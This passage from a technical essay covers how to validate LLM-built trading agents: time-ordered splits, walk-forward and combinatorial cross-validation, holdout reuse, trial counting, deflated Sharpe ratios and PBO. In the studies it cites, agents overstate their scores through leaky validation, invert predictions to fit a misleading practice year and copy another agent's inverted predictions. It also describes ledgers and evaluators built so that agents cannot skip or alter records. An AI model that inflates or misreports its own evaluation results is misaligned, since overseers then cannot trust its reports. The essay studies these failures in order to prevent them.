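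LLM agents make this mistake when they design their own validation. Bencsik and colleagues work at Everesteer, which runs the futures platform with hidden names and dates. They ran four Claude models on ten different prompts, five times per combination. Each agent received a file of training data, built a forecasting model and reported the model's performance on days the agent had set aside. The researchers then scored the model on four later years whose outcomes the agent never saw. The score was the daily rank correlation between predicted and actual 20-day returns, averaged over the four years. A typical run scored about 0.11.

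Of the 28 runs that validated on randomly chosen days, 26 reported a correlation more than 0.2 above their actual score. Their reported correlations were nearly three times the typical result or more. The 115 runs that validated on days in time order reported almost exactly what they later achieved, with a median difference of −0.009. Of these, 59 had also tuned their model on the validation days, which should have inflated the scores they reported, but the excess was at most 0.037 in all but three runs, all by Haiku 4.5. The descriptions of those three runs don't explain the scores they reported. One of the ten prompts prescribed a validation method with a gap between periods, and no agent given that prompt overstated its score by more than 0.049.

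The agents chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. On the seven prompts where the difference was clearest, Sonnet 5.5 used random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in five and Fable 5.1 in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the problem and chose a split that kept neighbouring days apart. Still, overlapping outcomes can explain why the reported scores were so far above the actual ones, and a difference between models is unlikely to.

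Bad validation may also have produced worse models. When the prompt asked for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, the median reported score was 0.400 too high for Sonnet and 0.448 too high for Haiku. Their actual scores were 0.056 and 0.061, about half those of Opus and Fable. An agent that validates on random days tends to choose settings that memorise neighbouring days and do badly on later ones. The experiment can't separate this effect from other differences between the LLMs.

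Splitting data by date doesn't prevent every inflated report. One Haiku run reported a correlation of 0.87 but scored 0.017. Its inputs included 14 other outcome columns, which were filled in for the training years but blank in the later data. Any split of the training file would have missed the error. A builder can catch it by running the model on a file that contains only the data that will be available when the model trades.

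### A well-separated year can still mislead

Everesteer divides history in a similar way to the timeline above. It leaves a gap of 41 trading days between the training data and a practice year, on which agents can see their scores, and a gap of 88 days between the practice year and four private test years. A prediction takes 21 trading days to resolve, so both gaps are long enough to prevent overlap between periods.

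Scores on the practice year were nevertheless a misleading guide to the private years. In the experiment just described, 96% of valid runs scored below zero on the practice year, while 98% scored above zero in all four private years. Across 361 models that agents built on the platform itself, the practice score had a correlation of −0.62 with the average private score, so selecting by practice score would have tended to keep the models that did worse in the private years.

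Some agents went further and inverted their predictions to fit the practice year. In two of the platform experiments, eight agents staked virtual money on inverted predictions. Five of them did so even though their own validation on older data had been positive. Across all the platform experiments, 24 of 25 stakes on inverted predictions lost, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes. At a New York event where people ran their own agents, the five agents that staked inverted models in the first round lost 10% to 34%, while the six that didn't gained 12% to 22%.

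One agent submitted single indicators as probes and found that the practice year differed from the 25 years of training history. The indicators' performance in the first private year correlated at 0.46 with their performance in the training history and at 0.00 with their performance in the practice year. A one-year selection period covers only a small part of the range of market regimes, so it may be atypical even if it is free of leaks. The private years come from the same history too, so the results don't establish that older data will always be the better guide.

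### Walk-forward testing

Walk-forward testing replaces the single selection period with several. Robert Pardo pioneered it in the 1990s, and *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) describes it as still the industry standard for realistic simulation. With the eight years from 2015 to 2022, a builder could proceed as follows:

1. Tune the agent on 2015 to 2017, leaving out the last 20 trading days.
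2. Freeze it and run it on 2018.
3. Tune again on 2016 to 2018 and run the result on 2019.
4. Continue until the last test year, 2022, and join the five test years into one record.

The rolling version always uses three years of data for tuning. The expanding version keeps the older data, so its tuning period grows from three years to seven, one year at a time, and averages five. More data makes the fit more precise, but the rolling version drops data from old conditions sooner, which helps if the market has changed.

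Each test year uses a different version of the agent, so the combined results measure the tuning procedure rather than any single version. If the procedure is an automated prompt search, the builder has to run the whole search five times, once for each test year. Searching once over all eight years and then replaying the winning prompt year by year is just an ordinary backtest, because the prompt was tuned on the same years used to test it.

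An agent's positions and memory can carry over from one period to the next. An agent that enters 2018 holding stocks from 2017 will earn or lose money on decisions from the tuning years. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) therefore resets the strategy's state at each boundary and leaves a purge gap before each test. A strategy must pass in a majority of test windows, with no catastrophic result in any of them, before the builder runs it on a final period with all settings locked.

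A majority rule is a weak filter on its own. If passing a window means making money, a strategy without skill that makes money in half of all years has an even chance of passing at least three windows out of five. Among 100 such candidates, about 50 would pass. The framework also skips windows with too little data to evaluate. A builder should report how many were skipped, because difficult years could otherwise go missing from the record of a strategy that hardly trades in them.

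Walk-forward testing protects against tuning on the future only if the builder doesn't change the method after seeing the test results. After five poor test years, a builder may change the prompt template or the length of the tuning window and rerun the test. The test years then help to choose the method. Nikolopoulos (2026) shows in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* that such searches produce statistically significant backtests even on synthetic data with returns that are unpredictable by construction. He proposes applying the random-returns check described earlier to the complete workflow, including the search, and rejecting any workflow that produces significant walk-forward results on random returns. For the workflows that pass, he measures how far the optimised score exceeds the walk-forward score on separate data.

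### Many test paths from one history

Walk-forward testing never tests on the earliest years. In the example, it tests on only five of the eight years, and the first version trains on only three. Cross-validation avoids both problems by dropping the requirement that training data come before test data. The builder cuts history into blocks, tests on each block in turn and trains on all the others. With ten blocks, every day is tested once and every version trains on about nine-tenths of the data, but in nine of the ten rounds some of the training data is later than the test. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) treats this as a general trade-off, in which no method can train on nearly all the data, test on all of it and keep everything in time order.

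When training data resumes after a test block, it needs a gap on that side as well, called an embargo. An indicator on 2 January 2019 that averages the previous 60 days is made almost entirely of 2018 prices, so training on it reveals something about a 2018 test block. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removes five days on each side of every test block for this reason. The right length depends on the data's memory, meaning how far back it reaches. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* puts the remaining leak near zero only when the embargo is about as long as that memory. For an indicator based on the past 252 trading days, that means discarding a full year after each block.

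Combinatorial purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2018, divides the history into blocks and tests on every possible combination of a fixed number of them. For example, eight years can be divided into four blocks: A (2015–16), B (2017–18), C (2019–20) and D (2021–22). Testing on two blocks at a time gives six splits.

| Train on | Test on | Where the test results go |
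|---|---|---|
| C, D | A, B | A to path 1, B to path 1 |
| B, D | A, C | A to path 2, C to path 1 |
| B, C | A, D | A to path 3, D to path 1 |
| A, D | B, C | B to path 2, C to path 2 |
| A, C | B, D | B to path 3, D to path 2 |
| A, B | C, D | C to path 3, D to path 3 |

Each block is used for testing three times, each time with a version trained on different data. The results can therefore be assembled into three complete records of the eight years, called paths, each with one result per block. In general, testing k of N blocks at a time gives N!/(k!(N − k)!) splits, and the number of paths is k/N times the number of splits. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten blocks and tested eight at a time, with 21 days each for purging and embargo. That gave 45 splits and 36 paths, but each version could train on only two of the ten blocks.

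The builder gets a distribution of Sharpe ratios instead of one. If the three paths have ratios of 1.4, 0.2 and −0.5, the result depends heavily on which years the agent learned from. But every path contains the same days, including the Covid crash of 2020, and none tests the agent on crashes that could have happened but didn't. Even 36 paths are therefore far from 36 independent histories, and the spread of their Sharpe ratios leaves out most of the uncertainty that comes from having only one market history.

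The method also suits some agents much better than others, and is most useful for numerical forecasts inside a larger system. If an expert wrote the prompt once and nothing in the agent depends on the training data, every split produces the same trades and the paths are identical, apart from the model's own randomness. If a search writes the prompt, 45 splits require 45 searches. Prompts and written notes can also carry later information into an earlier test period. If the instructions mention the crash of 2020 and the builder tests them on 2017, an embargo doesn't help, because it only removes the days next to the test block.

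In *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco (2024) compared the methods on synthetic markets with price jumps, changing volatility and regime shifts that they specified. Combinatorial purged cross-validation did best, with a lower probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) and a better deflated Sharpe ratio than the alternatives. Walk-forward testing was notably weak at preventing false discoveries, and its results varied more over time.

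I don't think the combinatorial method's better results are a reason to abandon time order. PBO, one of the measures used in the comparison, also recombines blocks of time, so it resembles the method that won. The comparison also used a synthetic market with fixed rules, where later years are as useful for predicting earlier ones as earlier years are for predicting later ones. Real markets change as traders respond to each other's strategies, and a method that learns from 2022 and tests on 2015 can't show whether a strategy would have survived that change. It is reasonable to use the combinatorial method to compare forecasts within the tuning period and a time-ordered test to judge the agent.

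### How a held-out period wears out

A held-out period gives an unbiased result only once. If the builder sees a bad result, changes the agent and tests again, the first result has influenced the second version. In the timeline above, an agent without skill has about a 5% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1 over the 34 months. If a builder tries ten unrelated agents without skill, the chance that at least one has a ratio above 1 is about 38%.

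Combining the ideas that scored well on held-out data overfits that data more than picking the single best one. Suppose 100 rules guess the market's direction at random and are tested on 252 held-out days. The best one will be right about 58% of the time by luck. If we reverse every rule that was right less than half the time and let all 100 vote, the vote is right on about 69% of those days, although the typical rule is then right on only 52.5%. On new days the vote is right half the time. An LLM optimizer does much the same thing when it reads a list of past ideas with their held-out scores and merges the ones that scored well.

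One agent's use of a period can also make that period a less reliable test for other agents. On Everesteer's platform, at least one agent copied the inverted predictions that another had put at the top of the public practice board, so both relied on the same misleading year.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to ask more questions of the same data in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A program keeps the held-out data hidden from the analyst. For each question, such as how often a rule gets the direction right, the program computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The threshold also includes noise, so the analyst learns little from whether the program switches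 to the held-out answer. The program stops answering questions once it has returned a fixed number of held-out answers.

This would defeat the vote among 100 random rules. With six years of training data and a threshold of 10 percentage points, a rule's accuracy on the training days and the held-out days would rarely differ by more than the threshold through chance alone. The builder would see only the training accuracy, learn nothing about the held-out days and have no basis for reversing the rules. But a threshold this wide also hides most differences that matter in trading, where a rule that is right 55% of the time would be very good.

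A narrower threshold needs more data. To keep the error of every answer below τ, the held-out data must contain roughly

√B × ln(m) / τ²

independent records, where m is the number of questions and B is the budget. This leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic terms. For 100 questions, a budget of 10 and an error of 2 percentage points, it comes to about 36,000 daily records, or 144 years. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and less noise may be enough in practice. On the other hand, it assumes independent records, and overlapping 20-day returns are far from independent. Counting each stock separately gives more records but helps less than it seems to, because stocks move together.

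The growth with m is slow, so the mechanism is valuable in fields with millions of records. With a few years of market data, it is mainly useful as a guide to how much feedback to release. A pass-or-fail result gives much less information than a Sharpe ratio reported to three decimals. With ten pass-or-fail results, a fixed search procedure can end at no more than 1,024 different agents, which limits the number of trials a later correction must allow for. The safest arrangement is to return nothing during the search. Bencsik and colleagues describe one such system, AQuA, in which the agent can't modify the evaluator and never receives results from the test window.

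### What published studies do

The survey by Xia and colleagues showed that time-ordered splits are fairly common in research on LLM trading. Separating selection from the final test is much rarer. Xu and colleagues found that none of the 18 papers they reviewed corrected for the number of versions tried. They chose the papers to represent different designs, so the figures can't be read as rates for the whole field.

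FinMem, an early paper on an agent with layered memory, compares several settings for the agent's appetite for risk and selects the one with the highest cumulative return during the test period. That makes the test period part of the tuning period, as defined here. FinMem also reports five repeated runs and a significance test, but neither corrects for this selection. If three settings had no skill and independent results over six months, the best would have an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.2. The actual inflation is probably smaller because settings of one agent trade similar stocks on the same days, but nobody has measured it.

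Short tests make such choices more harmful because luck has more effect on the results. Of ten papers with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Few tests covered clearly different conditions either. In their text, Xu and colleagues name four studies that reported results separately for at least two defined market periods: CryptoTrade, FS-ReasoningAgent, HedgeAgents and InvestorBench. Their table counts six because it includes FinCon and TiMi, whose evidence they rate in the text as only partial. Four is the safer count, because FinCon had one volatile window with nothing to compare it to, and TiMi's four cases differed in which currencies the agent traded, not in when.

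## Searching for a better agent and counting every trial

Picking the best of three settings inflates its score somewhat. An automated search may compare hundreds or thousands of versions, and the best can look excellent even if none has any skill. How good it looks depends mainly on the length of the tuning period and the number of trials. A trial is any version whose score could have led the builder to choose it.

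### Why the best of many versions looks good

Suppose a builder tests strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of zero on one year of data. By the 1/√Y rule, each measured ratio is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The more strategies the builder tests, the higher the best measured ratio tends to be.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the expected best of N independent draws:

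E_N ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of draws fall below 1.28. The other two symbols are constants, e ≈ 2.718 and γ ≈ 0.577.

The formula takes a weighted average of two levels. On average, one draw in N exceeds the lower level, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), and one in N × e exceeds the upper level. The best of N draws falls below the lower level with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, and below the upper level about 69% of the time. When N is large, the best draw follows the Gumbel distribution, whose mean lies 57.7% of the way from the lower level to the upper. For ten strategies, the levels are 1.28 and 1.79, so the expected best is 1.28 + 0.577 × 0.51 = 1.57. The exact answer is 1.54, and the approximation improves as N grows.

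Over Y years the standard deviation of each ratio is 1/√Y instead of 1, so the expected best is E_N/√Y.

| Independent trials | Three months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The length of the data matters more than the number of trials. Running ten times as many trials adds less than 1 to the one-year figure, while using three months of data instead of five years multiplies every figure by about 4.5.

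The table's figures are averages, and the best score from a large search exceeds its average about 43% of the time by luck alone. With 100 trials on one year of data, luck pushes the best score above 3 about 13% of the time. A score slightly above the table's figure is therefore weak evidence of skill. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) builds on this formula to define a statistic of the same name, which also allows for the uncertainty in the winner's own score.

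The table also assumes a true ratio of zero, but agents that hold stocks usually earn some of the market's return. If market exposure alone gives every version a true ratio of 0.5, all the figures rise by 0.5.

Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the effect by searching for the best version of an ordinary monthly trading rule on about four years of random daily prices. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the stop-loss level and whether to buy or sell short. The best of 8,800 combinations had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that did not account for the search put the chance that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1%, although the prices contained no pattern.

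For 8,800 independent strategies, the formula gives an expected best of about 1.9. A best of 1.27 corresponds to about 100 independent strategies. The combinations were far from independent, because two rules that enter a day apart hold the same position much of the time. One simulation gives only a rough estimate, but it shows that the number of combinations can greatly overstate the number of independent trials.

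The winner of such a search has an expected ratio of zero on new data if its past results don't affect its later ones. It can do worse if gains tend to reverse, for example when a crowded trade unwinds, because the search then tends to select strategies whose gains are about to reverse. To simulate an extreme case, Bailey and colleagues gave every strategy the same average return over the full period, so any strategy that was ahead in the first half had to fall behind in the second. They conclude that good backtests will often precede losses, but that depends on how often real strategies reverse, which a simulation can't establish.

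### How much history a search needs

The same formula gives a minimum backtest length. Suppose the builder wants the expected best of N skill-less strategies to be no higher than some ratio S. Setting E_N/√Y equal to S and solving for Y gives

Y = (E_N / S)².

For 45 trials, E_N is 2.236. With S = 1, the minimum is 2.236² = 5.0 years, and the expected best over five years is 2.236/√5 = 1.0. The minimum is about two years for seven trials, 6.4 years for 100 and 10.6 years for 1,000. The simpler bound 2 × ln(N)/S² overestimates the minimum, giving 7.6 years for 45 trials.

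The median test window in Zhang's audit of LLM trading papers was one year. That is long enough for only about four trials before the best would be expected to reach an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck alone. Agents built on recent models have even less usable history. Over the four and a half months of data after Claude Haiku 5.5's cutoff, the best of ten versions with no skill would have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.6.

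Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum as necessary but not sufficient, because it only keeps the average result of a pointless search down to S. Many such searches will still produce a winner above S.

### What changes when a language model runs the search

Language models make trials cheap. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, ran 53 searches, most with about 100 candidates, using the tool-based system that had earlier exposed the planted oracle. A search of 100 candidates cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 or $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, and took 28 to 80 minutes. A strategy with no skill has a 2.3% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 2 on one year of data. If GPT-4.1's candidates were independent, a builder would find such a Sharpe ratio after 44 attempts on average, for about 80 cents.

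The inflation grows slowly with the number of trials. Gencay calculated that the threshold for a search of 10,000 candidates should be about 1.5 times as high as for a search of 100, if the scores are equally spread out in both searches.

The model also bases later proposals on earlier scores, which can raise the inflation well above the table's figures. Suppose a strategy divides its money equally among 20 unrelated bets that have no edge, and the builder can choose the direction of each bet. The builder backtests the strategy once, then reverses one bet at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After 21 backtests, every bet points in the direction that happened to make money that year. The expected Sharpe ratio is 0.80 × √20 = 3.6, where 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard normal draw. The best of 21 independent strategies would have an expected ratio of only 1.9.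 The step-by-step search scores so much higher because it in effect finds the best of 2^20 combinations, more than a million, with only 21 backtests.

Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that treating the trials in their evolutionary search as independent is usually conservative, since perfectly correlated trials would produce no inflation. This holds for near-copies, but not in general for a search that adds one lucky change to another, as an evolutionary search is supposed to do.

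Similarity between proposals lowers the inflation. In the main GPT-4.1 searches, Gençay found that about 62% of candidates had daily returns with a correlation of at least 0.95 with an earlier candidate's. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was about 43%. A typical search of about 100 candidates contained 25 distinct hypotheses with GPT-4.1 and 44 with Claude Sonnet 5. The candidates in a full search amounted to only 6 to 8 independent return streams by one measure of overlap, and 10 to 32 by another.

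Nikolopoulos defines an effective number of strategies as

K² / (sum of all squared correlations),

where K is the number of strategies and the sum covers every entry of their correlation table, including each strategy's correlation of 1 with itself. With no correlation the sum is K, so the effective number is K. If all the strategies are identical, the sum is K² and the effective number is 1.

It is risky to put the effective number of strategies straight into the expected-maximum formula. Suppose 100 strategies all have correlations of 0.5 with each other. The effective number is 10,000/(100 + 9,900 × 0.25), or about 3.9, and the expected best of four independent strategies is about 1. But the true expected best is √(1 − 0.5) times the figure for 100 independent strategies, or about 1.8, which is what 16 independent strategies would produce. Nikolopoulos claims the result only for searches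 with a particular structure, such as families of related strategies.

The square-root factor is useful for versions of one agent that trade the same stocks. If each pair of their scores has a correlation of 0.9, the best score of 100 versions tested on one year is inflated by about 0.8 instead of 2.5. An inflation of 0.8 is still as large as the difference between many published agents and their benchmarks.

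Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that an LLM draws on economic reasoning and published research, so its proposals may be better than random ones. If so, more of the winner's score will be real, but the score will still include some luck. They suggest checking whether scores on later data rise along with the tuning scores as the search continues. If the search is only fitting noise, scores on the later data should stay flat or fall.

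In their searches, the share of proposals that scored higher than the program they modified ranged from 8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. But those scores come from the tuning year, so a high share could mean better ideas or a closer fit to that year's data.

A model's knowledge can also reflect trials that other people ran. Researchers have published hundreds of supposed predictors of stock returns, and Bailey and colleagues cite the view that most such findings are probably false. A model that proposes one of these predictors on its first attempt has run one backtest, but earlier researchers may have picked the predictor from many candidates using the same years of data.

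Kvasiuk and colleagues tried to rule out luck by comparing their most ambitious search, which evolved forecasts and trading rules together, with a random one. They imagined drawing 335 profits at random around the original strategy's 2024 profit and keeping the highest. The best evolved strategy's profit was 103 standard deviations above the original's, far higher than such a random search could reach.

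The comparison is much less decisive than it looks from that number. The standard deviation came from the original strategy, but the winner traded almost 15 times as much, so its profit would vary more. The Sharpe ratio, which removes most of the effect of size, rose from 4.81 to 8.85 in the tuning year, a gain of about four standard errors. The figure of 335 appears to count generations, and the paper's other searches tested about three programs in each, so this search may have tested about 1,000. The best of 1,000 independent draws around 4.81 would have an expected ratio of about 8.1. The winner beat that by less than one standard error, though the search selected on profit, which should leave less luck in the Sharpe ratio. The paper's main argument against luck is instead that the gains persisted on data from 2025.

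### What counts as a trial

The number of trials depends on what the builder was free to choose. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Because a language model's answers vary, the builder runs each configuration five times, which gives 60 results. Picking the configuration with the best average over its five runs counts as 12 trials, while picking the best single run counts as 60. With independent results on one year of data, the expected best result rises from about 1.7 for 12 trials to 2.3 for 60.

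In practice the increase would be smaller, because reruns of one configuration are tested on the same market. In the BlindTrade experiments, the yearly Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation of 0.22 across random seeds. Picking the best of five seeds would add about 0.26 (1.16 × 0.22) to a single configuration's score. This is small compared with market luck, but it comes entirely from selection, and the builder can avoid it by using the average across seeds.

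Testing one configuration on more stocks or periods doesn't automatically add trials, but it does if the builder then reports only those with good results.

A proposal counts as a trial only if it produced a score, because otherwise nobody could have chosen it for its score. Kvasiuk and colleagues also ran a search with Claude Code, a coding agent, in which 30 of 200 proposals failed because of faulty code, unusable replies or time limits. The other 170 count as trials, including those that scored badly.

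Adjusting numerical settings also adds trials. Kvasiuk and colleagues retuned eight trading settings for each forecast, using an optimizer that ran 120 backtests each time. Describing the result as one retuned strategy would leave out the other 119 alternatives. About half of the total improvement came from the first 30 backtests, which used random settings.

It is easy to forget trials that happened outside the main search:

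- An early version that the builder abandoned after a week of poor results.
- A change of score, window or stock list after a disappointing run.
- A complete search that the builder restarted with a different prompt. In a second Claude Code search, a slightly changed prompt led to a 49% gain in profit on the tuning year, compared with 607% in the search that Kvasiuk and colleagues describe in detail. They disclose both, but a builder who reported only the better search would be hiding a choice between searches.

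Changes made after looking at a chart are especially hard to count. Suppose a builder sees that the agent lost 15% in one week of March and adds a rule to hold cash whenever volatility doubles. The builder records one extra backtest. But if the loss had come in June after a run of bad earnings reports, the builder would have written a rule about earnings instead. By looking at the chart, the builder has in effect chosen one rule from many without having to run the others. Bailey and colleagues describe the same practice in researchers who add settings to remove trades they already know lost money.

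Leaving trials unreported has been compared to an old fraud. A forecaster tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each month with only the people who got the correct forecast. After ten months, one in 1,024 of the original recipients has seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to invest.

If the count is uncertain, the builder should use a high estimate. Overcounting makes little difference in a large search, since counting 200 trials instead of 100 raises the expected best one-year result only from 2.5 to 2.8. Omitting trials distorts the result more when the reported count is small. Someone who reports one trial after running ten hides an expected gain of about 1.6.

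### Recording every trial and fixing a plan

The most reliable count comes from software that records each evaluation automatically. In Gencay's system, a single function runs every backtest and adds the result to a trial ledger, so the model can't test a strategy without leaving a record. In the later study, the ledger starts with the initial strategy and any earlier trials, so a search of 100 candidates usually ends with 102 to 104 entries.

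Each log entry should include the prompt or code, the model version, the data window, the daily returns and the date. Daily returns are needed, not just average scores, because some later corrections compare strategies day by day. Xu and colleagues also want the log to include unsuccessful candidates, revisions made after someone looked at the returns, and decisions to stop.

Gençay also wrote a program that recalculates every decision in a search from the recorded scores and requires an exact match. This exposes a record that someone has altered afterwards. The program can't regenerate the model's proposals, which involve randomness, and it doesn't cover experiments outside the system. If a team starts a ledger after three months of informal testing, its count will therefore omit some of the earlier trials.

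Although the candidates overlapped heavily, Gençay used the full count during each search and calculated the effective number only afterwards. If the acceptance threshold depended on the effective number, a search could lower it by submitting many near-copies. Using the full count prevented this but raised the thresholds by 0.19 to 0.36 in yearly Sharpe ratio.

A builder can avoid the inflation altogether by writing down one hypothesis before seeing any results and testing only that one. A single trial involves no selection, so the usual standard error applies. For an LLM agent, the written plan has to fix the model, prompt, memory settings, stocks, dates, costs and score, because the builder could otherwise choose any of them after seeing results. Larger experiments can also follow a plan. Gençay froze the settings and the main outcome measure before the searches began, used automated tests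 to check the configurations against the plan, and dated the few later amendments.

A hypothesis fixed in advance can still be wrong. Gencay tested a human trader's rule system for gold as a single trial. The system gained 34% from 2007 to 2016 and lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold gained 257% in the later period. The count of one trial may also be too low, because the paper calls the first period the system's development decade, and if the trader tried other rules on those years, the ledger doesn't include them.

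### Limiting parameters and stopping early

Every adjustable setting gives a search more ways to fit the past. Bailey and colleagues point out that seven yes-or-no settings allow 128 combinations, and that if the combinations are independent, the expected best Sharpe ratio in a one-year backtest is above 2.6.

In MadEvolve, Kvasiuk and colleagues capped each program at 15 to 20 settings, depending on the run. Each setting had to be a named constant at the top of the code, where it was easy to count, and a program that exceeded the limit lost points. They introduced the limit after pilot runs without one produced strategies that fitted the tuning year well but failed on later data. They also decided against fitting each new program's settings automatically, because every program would then represent many trials.

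A limit of this kind reduces how closely one program can fit the past, but it doesn't limit how many programs the search tries. Their search for a better target-position rule tested 990 programs in 14.6 hours and found the winner after about 962. The model can also make a program more complex without adding a named setting, for example by adding a condition. The evidence for the limit comes from pilot runs, not a controlled comparison. Their Claude Code search for forecasting inputs used a related restriction. It allowed at most ten inputs and rejected any whose correlation with an already selected input was 0.85 or higher. They suggest that this may partly explain why the resulting forecast held up better on later data.

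Stopping rules limit the number of trials directly. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises one from *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. The builder lists all the versions that have a theoretical justification, tests a random 37% of them, then continues one at a time until a version beats everything before it. This is the classic solution to choosing the best candidate from a sequence. With a list of 100 versions, the builder still tests 74 on average, which lowers the expected best Sharpe ratio on one year of data only from 2.53 to 2.42. Having to write the list first is probably the larger benefit.

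Gençay tested a stricter rule. After every trial, the system calculates the best score expected from luck alone, given the number of trials so far and the spread of their scores. The search ends when this threshold has been at or above the best actual score for three evaluations in a row. In three searches with GPT-4.1, the rule stopped after 8 or 9 trials, at a cost of about 10 cents each. The selected strategies' results on later data were statistically indistinguishable from those of strategies selected by searches that ran to 100 candidates.

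A budget that rewarded success didn't reduce the number of trials. Each search started with 100 credits, used one per trial and gained 20 whenever a new best strategy passed the threshold. Each of the three searches earned one reward and ran to the limit of 100 candidates, and the rewarded strategies failed the final check.

The early stop worked well in searches that found nothing of value. None of the experiments included a strategy known to have a real edge, so they can't show how often the rule would stop a search just before it found one.

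## Correcting the best score for the search behind it

The best score from a search is partly luck. Several statistical methods use the log of every trial to estimate how much of that score luck could explain. The builder can apply them to the tuning period alone, before using any held-out data.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado designed the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) to correct for selection and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The first step is to calculate the threshold, which is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N skill-less trials:

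S₀ = √V × E_N,

where V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios and E_N is the expected best of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, given by the formula in the previous section. The second step measures how many standard errors separate the winner from the threshold, and converts the answer into a probability:

DSR = Φ( (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4) ).

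Here S is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of daily returns, g₃ is their skew and g₄ their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Φ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below the value in brackets. S₀ must also be in daily units.

With daily data the last square root is usually close to 1, so there is a convenient shortcut in yearly units:

DSR ≈ Φ( (S − S₀) × √Y ),

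where Y is the number of years. The usual pass mark is 0.95. For a single strategy fixed in advance, the threshold is zero.

The log doesn't always contain enough Sharpe ratios to estimate V. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) used the theoretical variance of a Sharpe ratio instead, because most of its 545 logged trials had produced other kinds of score. With 139 test days, the standard deviation is 0.085 a day. Multiplying this by E_N, which is 3.08 for 545 trials, gives a threshold of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None of the strategies came near it. The threshold is high as much because the test was short as because the search was long, since even ten trials would have given a threshold of about 2.1 a year.

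### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) measures how often a selection procedure picks a strategy that performs best on half of the data but falls below the median of its rivals on the other half. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) estimates this by recombining blocks of the logged returns, so the builder doesn't have to retrain or rerun anything.

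Suppose a search tried four strategies, and we cut their returns into four blocks of equal length. We score each strategy by the sum of its percentage returns to keep the arithmetic simple, although builders would normally use the Sharpe ratio.

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 8 | 6 | −5 | −3 |
| Reversal | −4 | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| News | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
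| Low risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks for selection and leave two for testing. For each split, we find the strategy with the highest score on the selection blocks and look up its rank on the test blocks.

| Select on | Winner | Test on | Winner's test score | Test rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Momentum (14) | C, D | −8 | 4th of 4 |
| A, C | News (5) | B, D | 4 | 1st of 4 |
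| A, D | Momentum (5) | B, C | 1 | 4th of 4 |
| B, C | Reversal (6) | A, D | 0 | 4th of 4 |
| B, D | News (4) | A, C | 5 | 1st of 4 |
| C, D | Reversal (12) | A, B | −6 | 4th of 4 |

The procedure then converts each rank into a number ω between 0 and 1 by counting up from the worst strategy and dividing by the number of strategies plus one. Last place becomes 1/5 and first place 4/5. The log odds, ln(ω/(1 − ω)), are −1.39 for last place and +1.39 for first. PBO is the share of splits where the log odds are zero or negative, in this case 4/6, or 67%.

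News has the highest score over all four blocks, so it would win the full search. It also came first on the test blocks both times the procedure selected it. The PBO of 67% therefore means that picking the leader on half of this history was an unreliable way to choose among the four strategies, not that News is a bad strategy.

Bailey and colleagues mention 5% as a customary limit for PBO. They recommend 16 blocks, which give 12,870 splits, and calculate that this many splits makes the estimate accurate to within one percentage point. The overall uncertainty is larger, because all the splits reuse the same 16 blocks of one history.

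They also applied the procedure to the earlier search of 8,800 trading rules on random prices. The PBO was 55%, close to the 50% expected when past rank is uninformative. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the winner's Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

PBO depends on which trials enter the table. Leaving out failures makes it too low, and so does adding strategies that were bound to fail, because the winner can then easily beat the median. When each proposal in a search builds on earlier results, Bailey and colleagues say only the final outcome of each search belongs in the table. Few builders of LLM agents run enough separate searches to do that. PBO can also be high when all the candidates are good and nearly equal, since their order is then mostly chance. A builder who searches for the strategy or settings with the lowest PBO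 will overfit PBO too.

### Testing the best strategy against a benchmark

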